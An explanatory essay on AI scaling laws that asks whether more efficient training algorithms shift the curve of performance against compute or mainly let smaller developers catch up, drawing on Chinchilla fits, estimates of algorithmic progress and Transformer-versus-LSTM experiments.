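# Do more efficient algorithms shift the curve of AI performance against compute, or only change who can benefit from scale?

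## What the curve is and what it would mean to shift it

Scaling laws are formulas that relate an AI model's performance to the resources used to train it. Researchers obtain them by training many models of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results. For language models the curve is fairly regular. More computation brings better performance, but each further improvement takes more computation than the last. Researchers also keep finding methods that reach the same performance with less computation. These methods might raise the performance everyone can achieve, or they might mostly let developers with small budgets reach levels that richer ones reached earlier. People disagree about this partly because they have different graphs in mind.

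### Compute, parameters, tokens and loss

A language model is a mathematical function that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The model has many adjustable values, called parameters. During training, a computer runs the model over batches of text and adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch to improve the predictions. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and C is the training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). As a rule of thumb, C ≈ 6ND, because each token takes about six operations per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction.

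The usual measure of performance is the loss, L, a model's average error in predicting text that it did not train on. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. A loss of 1.7, in natural logarithms, corresponds to being as unsure as when choosing among five or six equally likely tokens. Loss is convenient because it changes smoothly, but a low loss is not useful in itself. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) therefore distinguishes "performance", a hard metric such as loss, from "capabilities", the problems a model can solve in the real world, which may appear abruptly while the loss falls gradually.

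### The formula

The law that most later work starts from comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final losses with

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, where A sets the size of the penalty and α sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^β is the corresponding penalty for training on a finite amount of text.

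The published constants were slightly off. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.35, B = 2085 and β = 0.37. The original fit gave E = 1.69, but its optimisation routine had stopped too early.

Gopher and Chinchilla show how the terms trade off. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. With the corrected constants, the formula gives it a penalty of about 0.05 for its size and 0.13 for its data. Hoffmann and colleagues spent the same compute budget on Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its two penalties are about 0.08 each, a smaller total, and Chinchilla did beat Gopher on a large range of tasks. The improvement came from a better split of the same budget between parameters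 and data, not from a new kind of model.

For any budget C there is a best split, which one finds by minimising L(N, D) while holding 6ND equal to C. The best N then grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)), which for α and β of similar size means that parameters and tokens should grow about equally. Putting these back into the formula makes both penalties shrink at the same rate, so they merge into one term:

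L(C) = E + K·C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α+β)

This is the performance-compute curve. K combines the constants, E is the floor (the loss that the method approaches but never goes below), γ is the scaling exponent for compute, and L − E is the excess loss. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses K = 1070, γ = 0.155 and E = 1.7, which are derived from the original fit. On that curve, ten times the compute removes 30% of the excess loss, and halving the excess loss takes almost ninety times the compute.

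The curve is an empirical approximation, and both its floor and its form are uncertain. An earlier version, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020), had no floor, so loss kept falling towards zero. The correction by Besiroglu and colleagues moved the estimated floor by 0.12, nearly as much as the entire excess loss (0.14) that the curve in *Meek Models* gives for a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. *Skaling* (2026) tests a formula in which parameters and data interact. On one full set of training runs, the formula's error within the fitted range was about half that of the additive law (0.41 against 0.77), but far outside that range both errors were large and nearly equal (2.32 against 2.46).

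### Four things a new method can do

On a plot of excess loss against compute, with both axes logarithmic, the performance-compute curve is a straight line that slopes downward, and γ is its steepness.

The curve shifts sideways when a new method needs 1/m of the old compute to reach the same loss, whatever the scale. Here m is the method's compute multiplier, and the new curve is E + K·(mC)^(−γ). The line moves left by a factor of m and stays parallel to the old one, and the floor E does not change. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method with a multiplier of 2 at both 10¹⁵ and 10²⁵ FLOP. The horizontal gap between the lines is the compute saved at the same loss, and the vertical gap is the reduction in loss at the same compute. Pilz and colleagues call these the access effect and the performance effect.

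A *steeper slope* means that γ increases. The two lines move further apart as compute increases, so the compute multiplier grows. In Forethought's example, it rises from 2 at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 1000 at 10²⁵ FLOP. The lines cross at a low enough level of compute, and below that level the new method is worse than the old one.

With *a lower floor*, the new curve levels off at a lower height on a plain graph of loss. If E is the unpredictability of the text, no method can lower it for that same text, so a lower floor must mean something else. The important case is a developer with limited data, discussed again below.

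*A new curve.* Sometimes developers start to scale something different. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called this "shifting the paradigm" in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. His example was the addition of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Sliding or tilting the old curve cannot represent this change, so the graph needs a second curve. That curve often needs a different vertical axis, because success at mathematics or coding problems is a different quantity from error in predicting text.

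The table uses numbers to compare the sideways shift, the steeper slope and the lower floor. The curve for the old method comes from *Meek Models*, and the three new methods are hypothetical.

| Loss at a training compute of | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method (γ = 0.155, floor 1.7) | 2.29 | 1.99 | 1.84 |
| Sideways shift: compute multiplier of 10 | 2.12 | 1.90 | 1.80 |
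| Steeper slope: γ = 0.20, level with the old method at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2.18 | 1.89 | 1.78 |
| Lower floor: 1.6 | 2.19 | 1.89 | 1.74 |

The steeper slope and the lower floor give practically the same losses at 10²¹ and 10²³ FLOP and differ noticeably only at 10²⁵, so someone with results only from small runs could easily mistake one for the other. From about 10²⁶ FLOP, the method with the lower floor achieves losses below 1.7, which the old method could not reach with any amount of compute.

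The choice of formula can also hide the difference between a lower floor and a steeper slope. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses ordinary language models, which write from left to right, as its reference curve, and compares other designs with them by slope (the exponent) and sideways shift (the constant-factor gap). The power law it fits has no floor term, so a lower floor would appear as a steeper slope.

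### The answer depends on the axis

With physical compute on the horizontal axis, the question in the title of this subject has a trivial answer. A more efficient method is one that needs less compute for the same performance, so its curve lies to the left of the old one by definition. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines progress in AI software in just this way. (With dollars on the axis, which is how Pilz and colleagues draw it, cheaper chips move the curve too.)

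Effective compute is physical compute times the method's compute multiplier, relative to a stated older method. With the tenfold multiplier from the table, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP has an effective compute of 10²⁵, and its loss is 1.84, the same as the old method reaches with 10²⁵ FLOP. When loss is plotted against effective compute, every run with the new method lands on the old curve, so a constant multiplier moves the developer further along the curve without shifting it. One person can therefore say that algorithms keep shifting the curve and another that it has stayed put for years, even if they agree on every fact, because the first is using physical compute and the second effective compute.

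A single multiplier can't describe a gain that varies with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a function f(C), defined so that training with the new method on C/f(C) operations matches training with the old method on C. Anyone who knows the whole function can still convert runs into old-method compute, but a single value of f from small runs will give the wrong result for large ones. No conversion is possible when the new method reaches a lower loss than the old method could reach with any amount of compute.

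Epoch AI points out that the idea of shifting the curve also fits poorly with distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a larger one. If the largest existing model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, distillation can reproduce much of its ability with less compute, which moves the curve to the left. But it does not give a developer with 10²⁵ FLOP a better model than the one that already exists.

The third possible axis is compute with the training data held fixed. Set D to a fixed stock of text, D₀, and let only the model grow:

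L(N, D₀) = (E + B/D₀^β) + A/N^α

The part in brackets no longer shrinks. It is the data-limited floor, which lies above E by an amount that depends on how much text there is. If a method reduces the compute needed for each operation, or gets more out of each parameter, its curve starts to the left of the old one and then flattens onto the same horizontal line. The horizontal gap between the curves can stay at a factor of ten while the vertical gap shrinks to zero. But if a method is more data-efficient, and learns from D₀ tokens what the old method would have learned from k times as many, the floor drops to E + B/(kD₀)^β. This lowers the loss even for a developer with unlimited compute.

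Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* makes a related distinction for image recognition, between progress that augments compute and progress that augments data. It finds that more than three quarters of the progress augmented compute. For language models, the formula above needs a correction when developers train on the same text many times. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, provides one.

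### The argument that efficiency only changes who benefits

In short, the claim is that better algorithms make models of today's quality cheaper without making the best models much better. The fuller version below is a reconstruction, because no published work seems to state the whole claim.

1. Efficiency gains are constant compute multipliers. A method that saves a factor of ten for a small developer saves a factor of ten for a large one, and no more.
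2. When the training data are fixed, these gains leave the data-limited floor where it was.
3. The largest developers are already close enough to that floor that a further multiplier lowers their loss only slightly.
4. What developers scale stays the same, so the curve in question remains the relevant one.

Conclusion: the gains go mainly to smaller developers, who come within reach of performance that the largest developers already have.

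On a curve with a fixed floor, a compute multiplier of m lowers a developer's loss by its excess loss (the amount above the floor) times (1 − m^(−γ)). For a tenfold multiplier and γ = 0.155, that is 30% of the excess. In the table, loss falls by 0.18 for the developer with 10²¹ FLOP and by 0.04 for the developer with 10²⁵ FLOP. The smaller developer gets more than four times the improvement from the same multiplier because it starts further above the floor. With fixed data, the floor is higher and the large developer has even less excess loss to reduce.

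Each premise rules out one way the largest developers could pull ahead. If multipliers grew with compute, the savings would favour whoever has the most compute. A method that lowered the floor would let everyone, including the leaders, reduce loss further. Leaders still far above the floor would keep gaining, and if the thing being scaled changed, they could start on a new curve with more money than anyone else. The argument also measures benefit by the drop in loss. Someone who cares about rank, or about an ability that appears at a particular loss, could accept all four premises and still value the leaders' 0.04 drop quite highly.

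Parts of this argument have already been published. The model in *Meek Models* comes closest. In it, efficiency grows at the same rate for every developer, all developers predict text from one fixed distribution, and diminishing returns bring the small developer's loss towards the leader's. However, the model's loss floor is the ordinary E, and it sets no limit on the supply of text. Pilz and colleagues describe how a performance ceiling would reduce what leaders gain from efficiency while others catch up, but they present this as a possibility for some applications and treat a data shortage separately.

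On the opposing view, which Amodei states most directly, companies use every gain in efficiency to train more capable models because greater capability is so valuable, so the best models improve along with the cheap ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues estimate that the largest historical gains in training efficiency grew with the amount of compute, which is a reason to expect the leading companies to benefit most.

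## Gains that act as a constant multiplier of compute

Amodei's view that the best models improve along with the cheap ones starts from sideways shifts in the curve of performance against compute. A better architecture, or a more efficient way to run a model on the same chips, has the same effect as multiplying the available compute. Amodei says every leading AI company regularly finds such multipliers, most of them about 1.2x, some about 2x, and occasionally one of about 10x. Chinchilla's mid-sized gain over Gopher came from a better split between parameters and training tokens. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculate that this split cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 2 to 4 at the scale of the largest models of the time.

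Small gains multiply together, so four gains of 1.2x give slightly more than 2x, as long as each saves compute that the others don't.

### What a multiplier buys at different budgets

Amodei illustrates the idea with invented numbers. A model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%. Every tenfold increase in budget adds 20 points, so for a budget of B million dollars

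score = 20 + 20·log₁₀(B)

With a compute multiplier of m, each dollar does the work of m dollars. The score becomes 20 + 20·log₁₀(mB), which is the old score plus 20·log₁₀(m). The added term does not contain B. A 2x multiplier therefore adds about 6 points and a 10x multiplier adds 20, whether the developer has $1 million or $100 million. A routine 1.2x gain adds 1.6 points. (The line has to bend somewhere, since it reaches 100% at $10 billion.)

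A given multiplier removes the same percentage of every developer's excess loss. On the curve used in the earlier table, a multiplier of 1.2 removes 3% and a multiplier of 2 removes 10%. The tenfold multiplier in that table removed 30%, which lowered the loss by 0.18 for the small developer and 0.04 for the large one.

The same multiplier therefore benefits every developer equally when measured in points, but mostly benefits the small developer when measured in loss. These results are compatible. If ten times the compute always adds 20 points and always removes 30% of the excess loss, then removing 30% of the excess loss corresponds to a gain of 20 points wherever a developer starts, so the leader's 0.04 drop in loss adds as many points as the small developer's 0.18 drop. This weakens the argument that efficiency only changes who benefits, because that argument depends on measuring the leaders'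 gain by the drop in their loss.

Real benchmark results give some support to a curve measured in points. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve in the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and fitted the capabilities and difficulties to 1,324 scores. The fit used no information about compute, yet the estimated capabilities rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The line may still bend for models larger than those in the data, and a single number hides models' different strengths.

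### Retraining models to one fixed score

The most direct way to find a multiplier is to train with both the old method and the new one. Hernandez and Brown did this for image classifiers in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network whose top five predictions included the right label for 79.1% of images in ImageNet, a standard test. They trained later designs, mostly from open-source code, and counted the operations each used to match AlexNet.

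By 2019 the most efficient design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It made 22 times fewer passes over the training images and used half as many operations per pass. Over seven years, efficiency therefore doubled every 16 months, or grew 1.68x a year. Amodei gives the same 1.68x figure for a paper his team published in 2020.

The 44x gain depends on some details that have little to do with algorithmic progress. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes over the data. If its developers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a gain of 30x. Hernandez and Brown also changed how the learning rate fell during training, which often raised the measured efficiency of newer models by a factor of 2 to 4 with little effect on their final accuracy.

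The choice of target matters even more. In its study of image classifiers, Epoch AI found that the estimated pace of progress can vary about tenfold between an easy target and a hard one. Old methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so better algorithms seem to contribute little. They might need vastly more compute to reach a hard target, in which case algorithms seem to explain nearly all of the progress. If the old and new curves were exactly parallel, the choice of target would make no difference, because the horizontal gap between them would be the same at every level of performance. This sensitivity suggests that a constant multiplier is at best an approximation.

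*Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) describes another difficulty with language models. "The same performance" could mean the same error on either of two standard text collections, Penn Treebank and WikiText-103. It could also include the length of text a model can handle, which has improved along a different path from prediction error.

### Fitting one formula to many models

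Ho and colleagues collected results for about 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, rather than retraining old ones. They adjusted the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to treat a model from year Y as if it had N·e^(p(Y−Y₀)) parameters and D·e^(q(Y−Y₀)) training tokens. Here N and D are the model's actual counts, Y₀ is a reference year, and p and q are yearly rates of improvement, estimated by fitting the formula to the results. Compute is proportional to N times D, so effective compute grows at a yearly rate of p + q.

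"Algorithmic progress in language models" found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This is an efficiency gain of about 2.8x a year, with a range of 1.8x to 5.3x. Over eleven years, halving every 8 months reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 90,000, while the two ends of the interval give factors of about 700 and almost 90 million. Epoch AI later reported an interval of 1.5x to 64x a year for the same study, using updated data. Growth in compute still contributed more to the overall improvement in performance than better algorithms did.

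Ho and colleagues made two modelling choices that affect what we can conclude about the curve. They generally left out the floor E because they could not estimate it reliably from their data. They also assumed a constant multiplier in their main formula, where time scales the inputs but leaves the exponents unchanged. As a check, they fitted versions with different exponents, including exponents that change over time. These typically explained 88 to 91% of the variation in held-out results, compared with about 91% for the main version. A constant multiplier therefore fits the history well, but a curve that gets steeper fits it nearly as well.

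Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a more basic problem. The formula treats all models from the same year as having equally good algorithms, but some developers have better methods than others, and they decide how much to scale up after seeing how good their methods are. Records of their choices therefore mix the effects of compute and algorithmic quality. If the developers with the best methods also train on the most data, the fit attributes some of the algorithms' effect to data, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. If they instead stop at a modest amount of data because they are already ahead, the estimate is too high.

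The effect can be large. Whitfill simulated data efficiency progress at a true rate of 45% a year. The standard fit gave an estimate of 16.5% when the correlation between method quality and the logarithm of dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He warns that the exact numbers depend on how much developers differ.

In the real data, the error may make the estimated rate of progress too high. Controlled experiments, which keep the method fixed, give a scaling exponent for data of about 0.37, while the fit by Ho and colleagues gives about 0.04. The estimated rate is the yearly gain divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high. If the same correction applied to the whole estimate, 2.8x a year would become about 1.12x. Whitfill calls this very much a first-pass argument, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons,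 and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

### Newer estimates

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues take a different route and describe each model by

capability = k·ln(compute) + b

The slope k is how much capability rises with a given increase in compute, and b is the quality of the method. The estimate of k comes from families of models that one developer had trained in several sizes with the same algorithms and data, so that only the amount of compute differed. This avoids part of Whitfill's problem. Only three families had enough data, all of them generations of Meta's Llama with four models each, and their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

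The uncertainty is wide, from 1x to 50x a year, and most of it comes from the slope, k. Llama 2's slope of 0.20 gives an estimate of 4x, while Llama 3.1's slope of 0.12 gives 20x. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1's slope is so low. Selecting the models with the best methods at each date, instead of the most capable models, raises the central estimate from 6x to 9x. In every version, they assumed a parallel shift because they did not have enough data to test whether the gain depends on scale.

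A multiplier expresses an improvement in method as the increase in compute that would have produced the same improvement. Because of the division by k, a modest improvement in method becomes a very large multiplier where extra compute improves performance only slightly. A high rate of algorithmic progress can therefore reflect poor returns to compute as much as good algorithms.

Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of 10x a year for algorithmic progress, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, including improvements made after the initial training on text. It argues that better training data probably account for much of this, so "algorithmic progress" is something of a misnomer. It also makes a simpler estimate by comparing two models trained with the same amount of compute. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b does substantially better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a test of exam-style questions, which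 suggests a rate of 2x to 5x a year.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that are close together, between 3x and 4x a year, but the agreement is weaker than it looks because they are estimates of different quantities. The 2024 fit by Ho and colleagues covers training on text up to 2023. Amodei's figure of about 4x is an informal guess by a company's chief executive. The figure of about 3x from *Price of Progress* is based on the prices of using existing models of a given quality.

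### Catching up is different from moving the frontier

The highest recent estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It covers catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability falls after some model has first reached it. Frontier progress, by contrast, is how far improved methods raise the best capability that a given amount of compute can produce.

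The post uses thresholds on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each threshold, it fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The training compute needed to reach a threshold falls by a factor of 16 a year on the median line, and by a factor of 57 on a weighted average. After considering other evidence, the author expects a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

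Estimates from individual thresholds range from 2x to 30,000x, and some of the lines pass through only two models. Sometimes the first model to reach a threshold used far more compute than it needed. Grok 3 was the first in the data to reach one threshold, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less estimated compute, although nobody had discovered a much better algorithm in that week. After a commenter objected that cases like this drove the result, the author reran the analysis without Grok 3 and another very large model, Llama 3.1-405B. The median stayed at 16x and the weighted average fell to 44x. The median therefore seems fairly robust to these outliers, but the spread between thresholds is a good reason to distrust any exact number.

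*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* also compares two models from the same Chinese developer. Qwen3-30B-A3B beat Qwen2.5-72B about seven and a half months after it came out, with roughly a tenth of the training compute, which corresponds to about 40x a year. But the newer model writes much longer answers and costs more to run, so part of the saving in training came back as a cost in use. (This is a common feature of reasoning models.)

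If efficiency gains were a single constant multiplier of compute, catch-up and frontier progress would run at the same rate, because the multiplier would be the same at every level of performance. The rates differ when a saving depends on someone having already trained a stronger model, as distillation does. A developer that is catching up also knows, unlike the leader, that the goal is achievable and often roughly how to get there. Savings of this kind only widen access to performance that the leader has already reached, so a catch-up rate of 16x a year does not mean that the leaders' own methods improve by 16x a year.

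We can't attribute the whole difference between 6x and 16x to this kind of effect, though, because the two analyses use different benchmarks and mostly different models. Ho and colleagues also tried to exclude models trained on the outputs of larger ones, while MIRI deliberately included them. When Ho and colleagues fitted lines to thresholds in much the same way as the post, they got about 10x a year, with a range of 2x to 400x, and considered the method unreliable.

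Frontier progress is harder to measure because researchers need to know what the old method would have achieved with far more compute than anyone gave it at the time. They usually have to estimate this by extrapolating the old method's curve. Hernandez and Brown thought that new capabilities probably make up a larger share of progress than the efficiency gains they could observe.

The last column of the table shows how long it takes, at each yearly rate, to cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 100.

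| Estimate | What it covers | Compute multiplier per year | Years to a hundredfold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7x | 8.9 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8x (1.8x to 5.3x) | 4.4 |
| Amodei | Informal guess, January 2025 | 4x | 3.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmarks, most capable models | 6x (1x to 50x) | 2.6 |
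| Epoch AI | Best guess, all stages of training | 10x (2x to 50x) | 2.0 |
| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023–2025, median | 16x | 1.7 |

On most of the language-model estimates, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute would need about two to four years to reach the leader's present level. If both kept their budgets fixed and used the same methods, the gap between their scores would stay the same, at 40 points in Amodei's example.

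### Ord's objection

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in his essay *The Scaling Paradox* (January 2025) that gains of this sort don't change the shape of the curve of performance against compute, which he considers the real problem. He uses estimates that training compute rises about 4x a year while algorithms cut the compute needed by about 3x, so effective compute grows about 12x a year. He does not dispute that this has brought impressive progress.

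Solving the formula from the coding example for the budget shows the problem:

cost in millions of dollars = 10^((score − 20)/20) / m

The multiplier m only divides the whole cost by a constant. The score is in the exponent, so each additional 20 points multiplies the cost by ten, however large m is. With m = 1, a developer pays $100 million for 60% and $1 billion for 80%. With m = 10, it pays $10 million and $100 million for the same scores. Ord points out that computer scientists would not see much progress if researchers kept lowering the constant factor on a problem that takes exponential time.

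The problem is somewhat milder for loss, because the required compute grows as a power of the desired accuracy rather than exponentially, but the power is very high. On Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 curve, halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. Ord also notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before, and that in most other fields people would expect a perceptible improvement from 70 times the resources. He allows that the results of scaling may still be valuable enough to justify the cost, and that someone may yet find a method with a much better curve.

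Ord is right that any single multiplier moves the curve sideways without changing its slope. But the constant at the front keeps changing. If it falls by a factor of g every year, then after t years m is g^t, and the score at an unchanged budget has risen by 20·t·log₁₀(g) points. Each further point still takes exponentially more compute, but the compute needed for every point is also falling exponentially, so the score rises steadily on a flat budget. At 3x a year it rises about 9.5 points a year, and at 6x about 15.6. In terms of loss, 3x a year removes about 16% of the remaining excess each year, so the absolute improvement shrinks over time and the loss never goes below the floor.

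Ho and colleagues estimate that, for real models at constant compute, better methods raise capability by about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5), compared with 0.55 units a year for the frontier as a whole. On their scale, GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4. At 0.3 units a year, an improvement of that size would take about three and a half years with no increase in compute. If methods didn't change, it would take around 500 times the compute, based on their average slope of capability against compute.

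The reply works only while the constant keeps falling, which is not guaranteed. Hernandez and Brown thought that rising investment in AI had probably been important for sustaining the pace they measured, and they cited research showing that each doubling of chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A developer with a flat budget might also miss some of the gains if they appear only in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues found that the innovations they tested were together worth only 7.9x at about 10¹⁵ FLOP, far less than others have estimated for the largest models.

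## Gains that depend on how much compute is used

A single yearly multiplier is accurate only if new methods save the same share of compute in small and large training runs. Some may save a larger share in large runs, which would make the curve of performance against compute steeper.

Gundlach and colleagues describe such gains with the function f(C) introduced earlier, where the new method needs C/f(C) operations to match the old one on C. Suppose the old method's loss is E + K₁·C^(−a₁) and the new method's is E + K₂·C^(−a₂). The floor E is the same for both, so the losses match when the excess losses match:

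K₁·C^(−a₁) = K₂·(C/f)^(−a₂)

Solving for f gives

f(C) = (K₁/K₂)^(1/a₂) · C^(1 − a₁/a₂)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero, so f is constant and the curve shifts sideways. If a₂ is larger than a₁, f grows with compute. If a₂ is smaller, f shrinks, and at some scale the new method becomes worse than the old one. For the steeper method in the first table of losses, f is about 3 at 10²¹ FLOP, 8 at 10²³ and 22 at 10²⁵.

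When the multiplier grows with compute, its value also depends on which method's compute is the starting point. In the formula, C is the old method's compute. If C is instead the new method's compute, and the multiplier is the compute the old method would have needed divided by C, it grows faster, as C^(a₂/a₁ − 1). The two multipliers can differ several-fold when the new method has a steeper slope, so the starting point needs to be specified. This is unnecessary for a constant multiplier, which is the same from either starting point.

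### Refinements to the Transformer

The Transformer, introduced in 2017, is the design behind most current language models, but developers have since replaced many of its parts. Gundlach and colleagues measured how much compute these replacements save by using ablations, experiments that change one component and record how much more compute the altered model needs to reach the same loss. Their test model had 3.6 million parameters. They set the target loss at 5.3, the lowest that every altered version could reach. This loss corresponds to guessing among about 200 equally likely tokens.

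The largest saving, 1.87x, came from moving the normalisation step from after each layer to before it. Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range. Replacing SGD, an older optimiser, with AdamW saved 1.67x; an optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into adjustments of its parameters. A newer way of encoding each token's position saved 1.44x and a newer activation function saved 1.17x. The choice among common learning-rate schedules made less than 5% difference.

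These gains don't multiply. Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components to their 2017 versions at once. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern model should be 3.55x as efficient as this older one, but they measured 1.33x. For the full change from the type of network that preceded the Transformer to the modern model, multiplication predicts 21.7x and they measured 7.9x. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might do worse than it did in a Model T. When components suit one another, replacing them one at a time makes each look more important.

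The exact figures are uncertain because they depend on how the gaps are measured. Using individual training runs instead of lines fitted through many runs changes 1.33x to 2.7x and 7.9x to 5.9x. The total is small either way. Gundlach and colleagues add rough estimates from other work for mixture-of-experts designs (2x), better datasets (3x) and better tokenisers (1.6x), and reach only about 76x, while the fit by Ho and colleagues implies about 22,000x over roughly the same period.

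### From LSTMs to Transformers

One explanation for the missing factor is that the large gains appear only in large training runs. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) at a range of sizes. LSTMs were the usual choice for language before 2017. An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, whereas a Transformer can look back at earlier tokens directly. The Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million, and both learned from the same web text. Gundlach and colleagues then subtracted a floor of 1.9 and fitted a straight line on logarithmic axes to each family's best results from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards.

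The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the 2017-style Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. The two Transformer lines are almost parallel, so the refinements since 2017 seem to multiply efficiency by a constant factor. The change from SGD to AdamW, tested in a separate set of runs, seems to do the same. The LSTM's line is clearly flatter. At a loss of 3.4 above the floor, the modern Transformer is 7.9x as efficient as the LSTM. (This is the same 7.9x as above, since the floor is 1.9 and the total loss is therefore 5.3.) At 2.5 above the floor the gap is 29x, and extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2017 it is about 77x.

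Other estimates for 2017 are similar. Ho and colleagues put the Transformer's gain at about 60x. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, derived 20x to 50x from the translation results in the original Transformer paper. In those results, a Transformer with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP did at least as well as the best earlier English-to-French model with 7.7 × 10¹⁹. Gundlach and colleagues also cite Droppo and Elibol (2021), who found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs in speech too.

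### Splitting the budget between parameters and data

The second gain that grows with scale comes from dividing compute better between model size and training data, and it needs no new kind of model. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended that developers spend most of any extra compute on a larger model, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. Hoffmann and colleagues later advised increasing both about equally. Gundlach and colleagues assume Hoffmann's loss formula is correct and calculate how much compute a developer wastes by following Kaplan's rule.

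For a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023, Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. The best split is closer to 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens, and it reaches the same loss as Kaplan's split with 3.7 times less compute. By their formula, the saving is only 1.1x at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 1.2x at 10²⁰, near the sizes on which Kaplan and colleagues based their rule, but 18x at 10²⁴.

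No single pair of exponents describes this gain. Under Kaplan's rule, the penalty for limited model size shrinks quickly while the penalty for limited data shrinks slowly, so the curve bends as the data penalty becomes the larger of the two. The curve approaches a flatter straight line only at very large amounts of compute, where the saving grows as C^0.508. A developer can make the correction from Kaplan's rule only once, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which developers had followed that rule.

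### The reconstruction for 2023

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 compute, switching from LSTMs to Transformers that follow Kaplan's rule gave a 352x gain, and the better split a further 3.7x. The gains they treat as constant contribute another factor of 2.6, from 1.3x for the refinements and 2x for mixture-of-experts designs. The total is about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year from 2012 to 2023. Because the factors multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms. On that measure, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total, and the switch to Transformers alone accounts for 72%.

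The total is extrapolated far beyond the experiments. The largest Transformer tested saw 40 tokens per parameter, so by the rule C ≈ 6ND it used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The reconstruction extends the Transformer's line to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, some 65,000 times as much compute. The published fits reproduce the total only if the multiplier starts from the Transformer's compute. An LSTM would then need 1,300 times as much, or nearly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM in the experiments. If the multiplier starts instead from an LSTM with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the same two lines give a value of only about 230.

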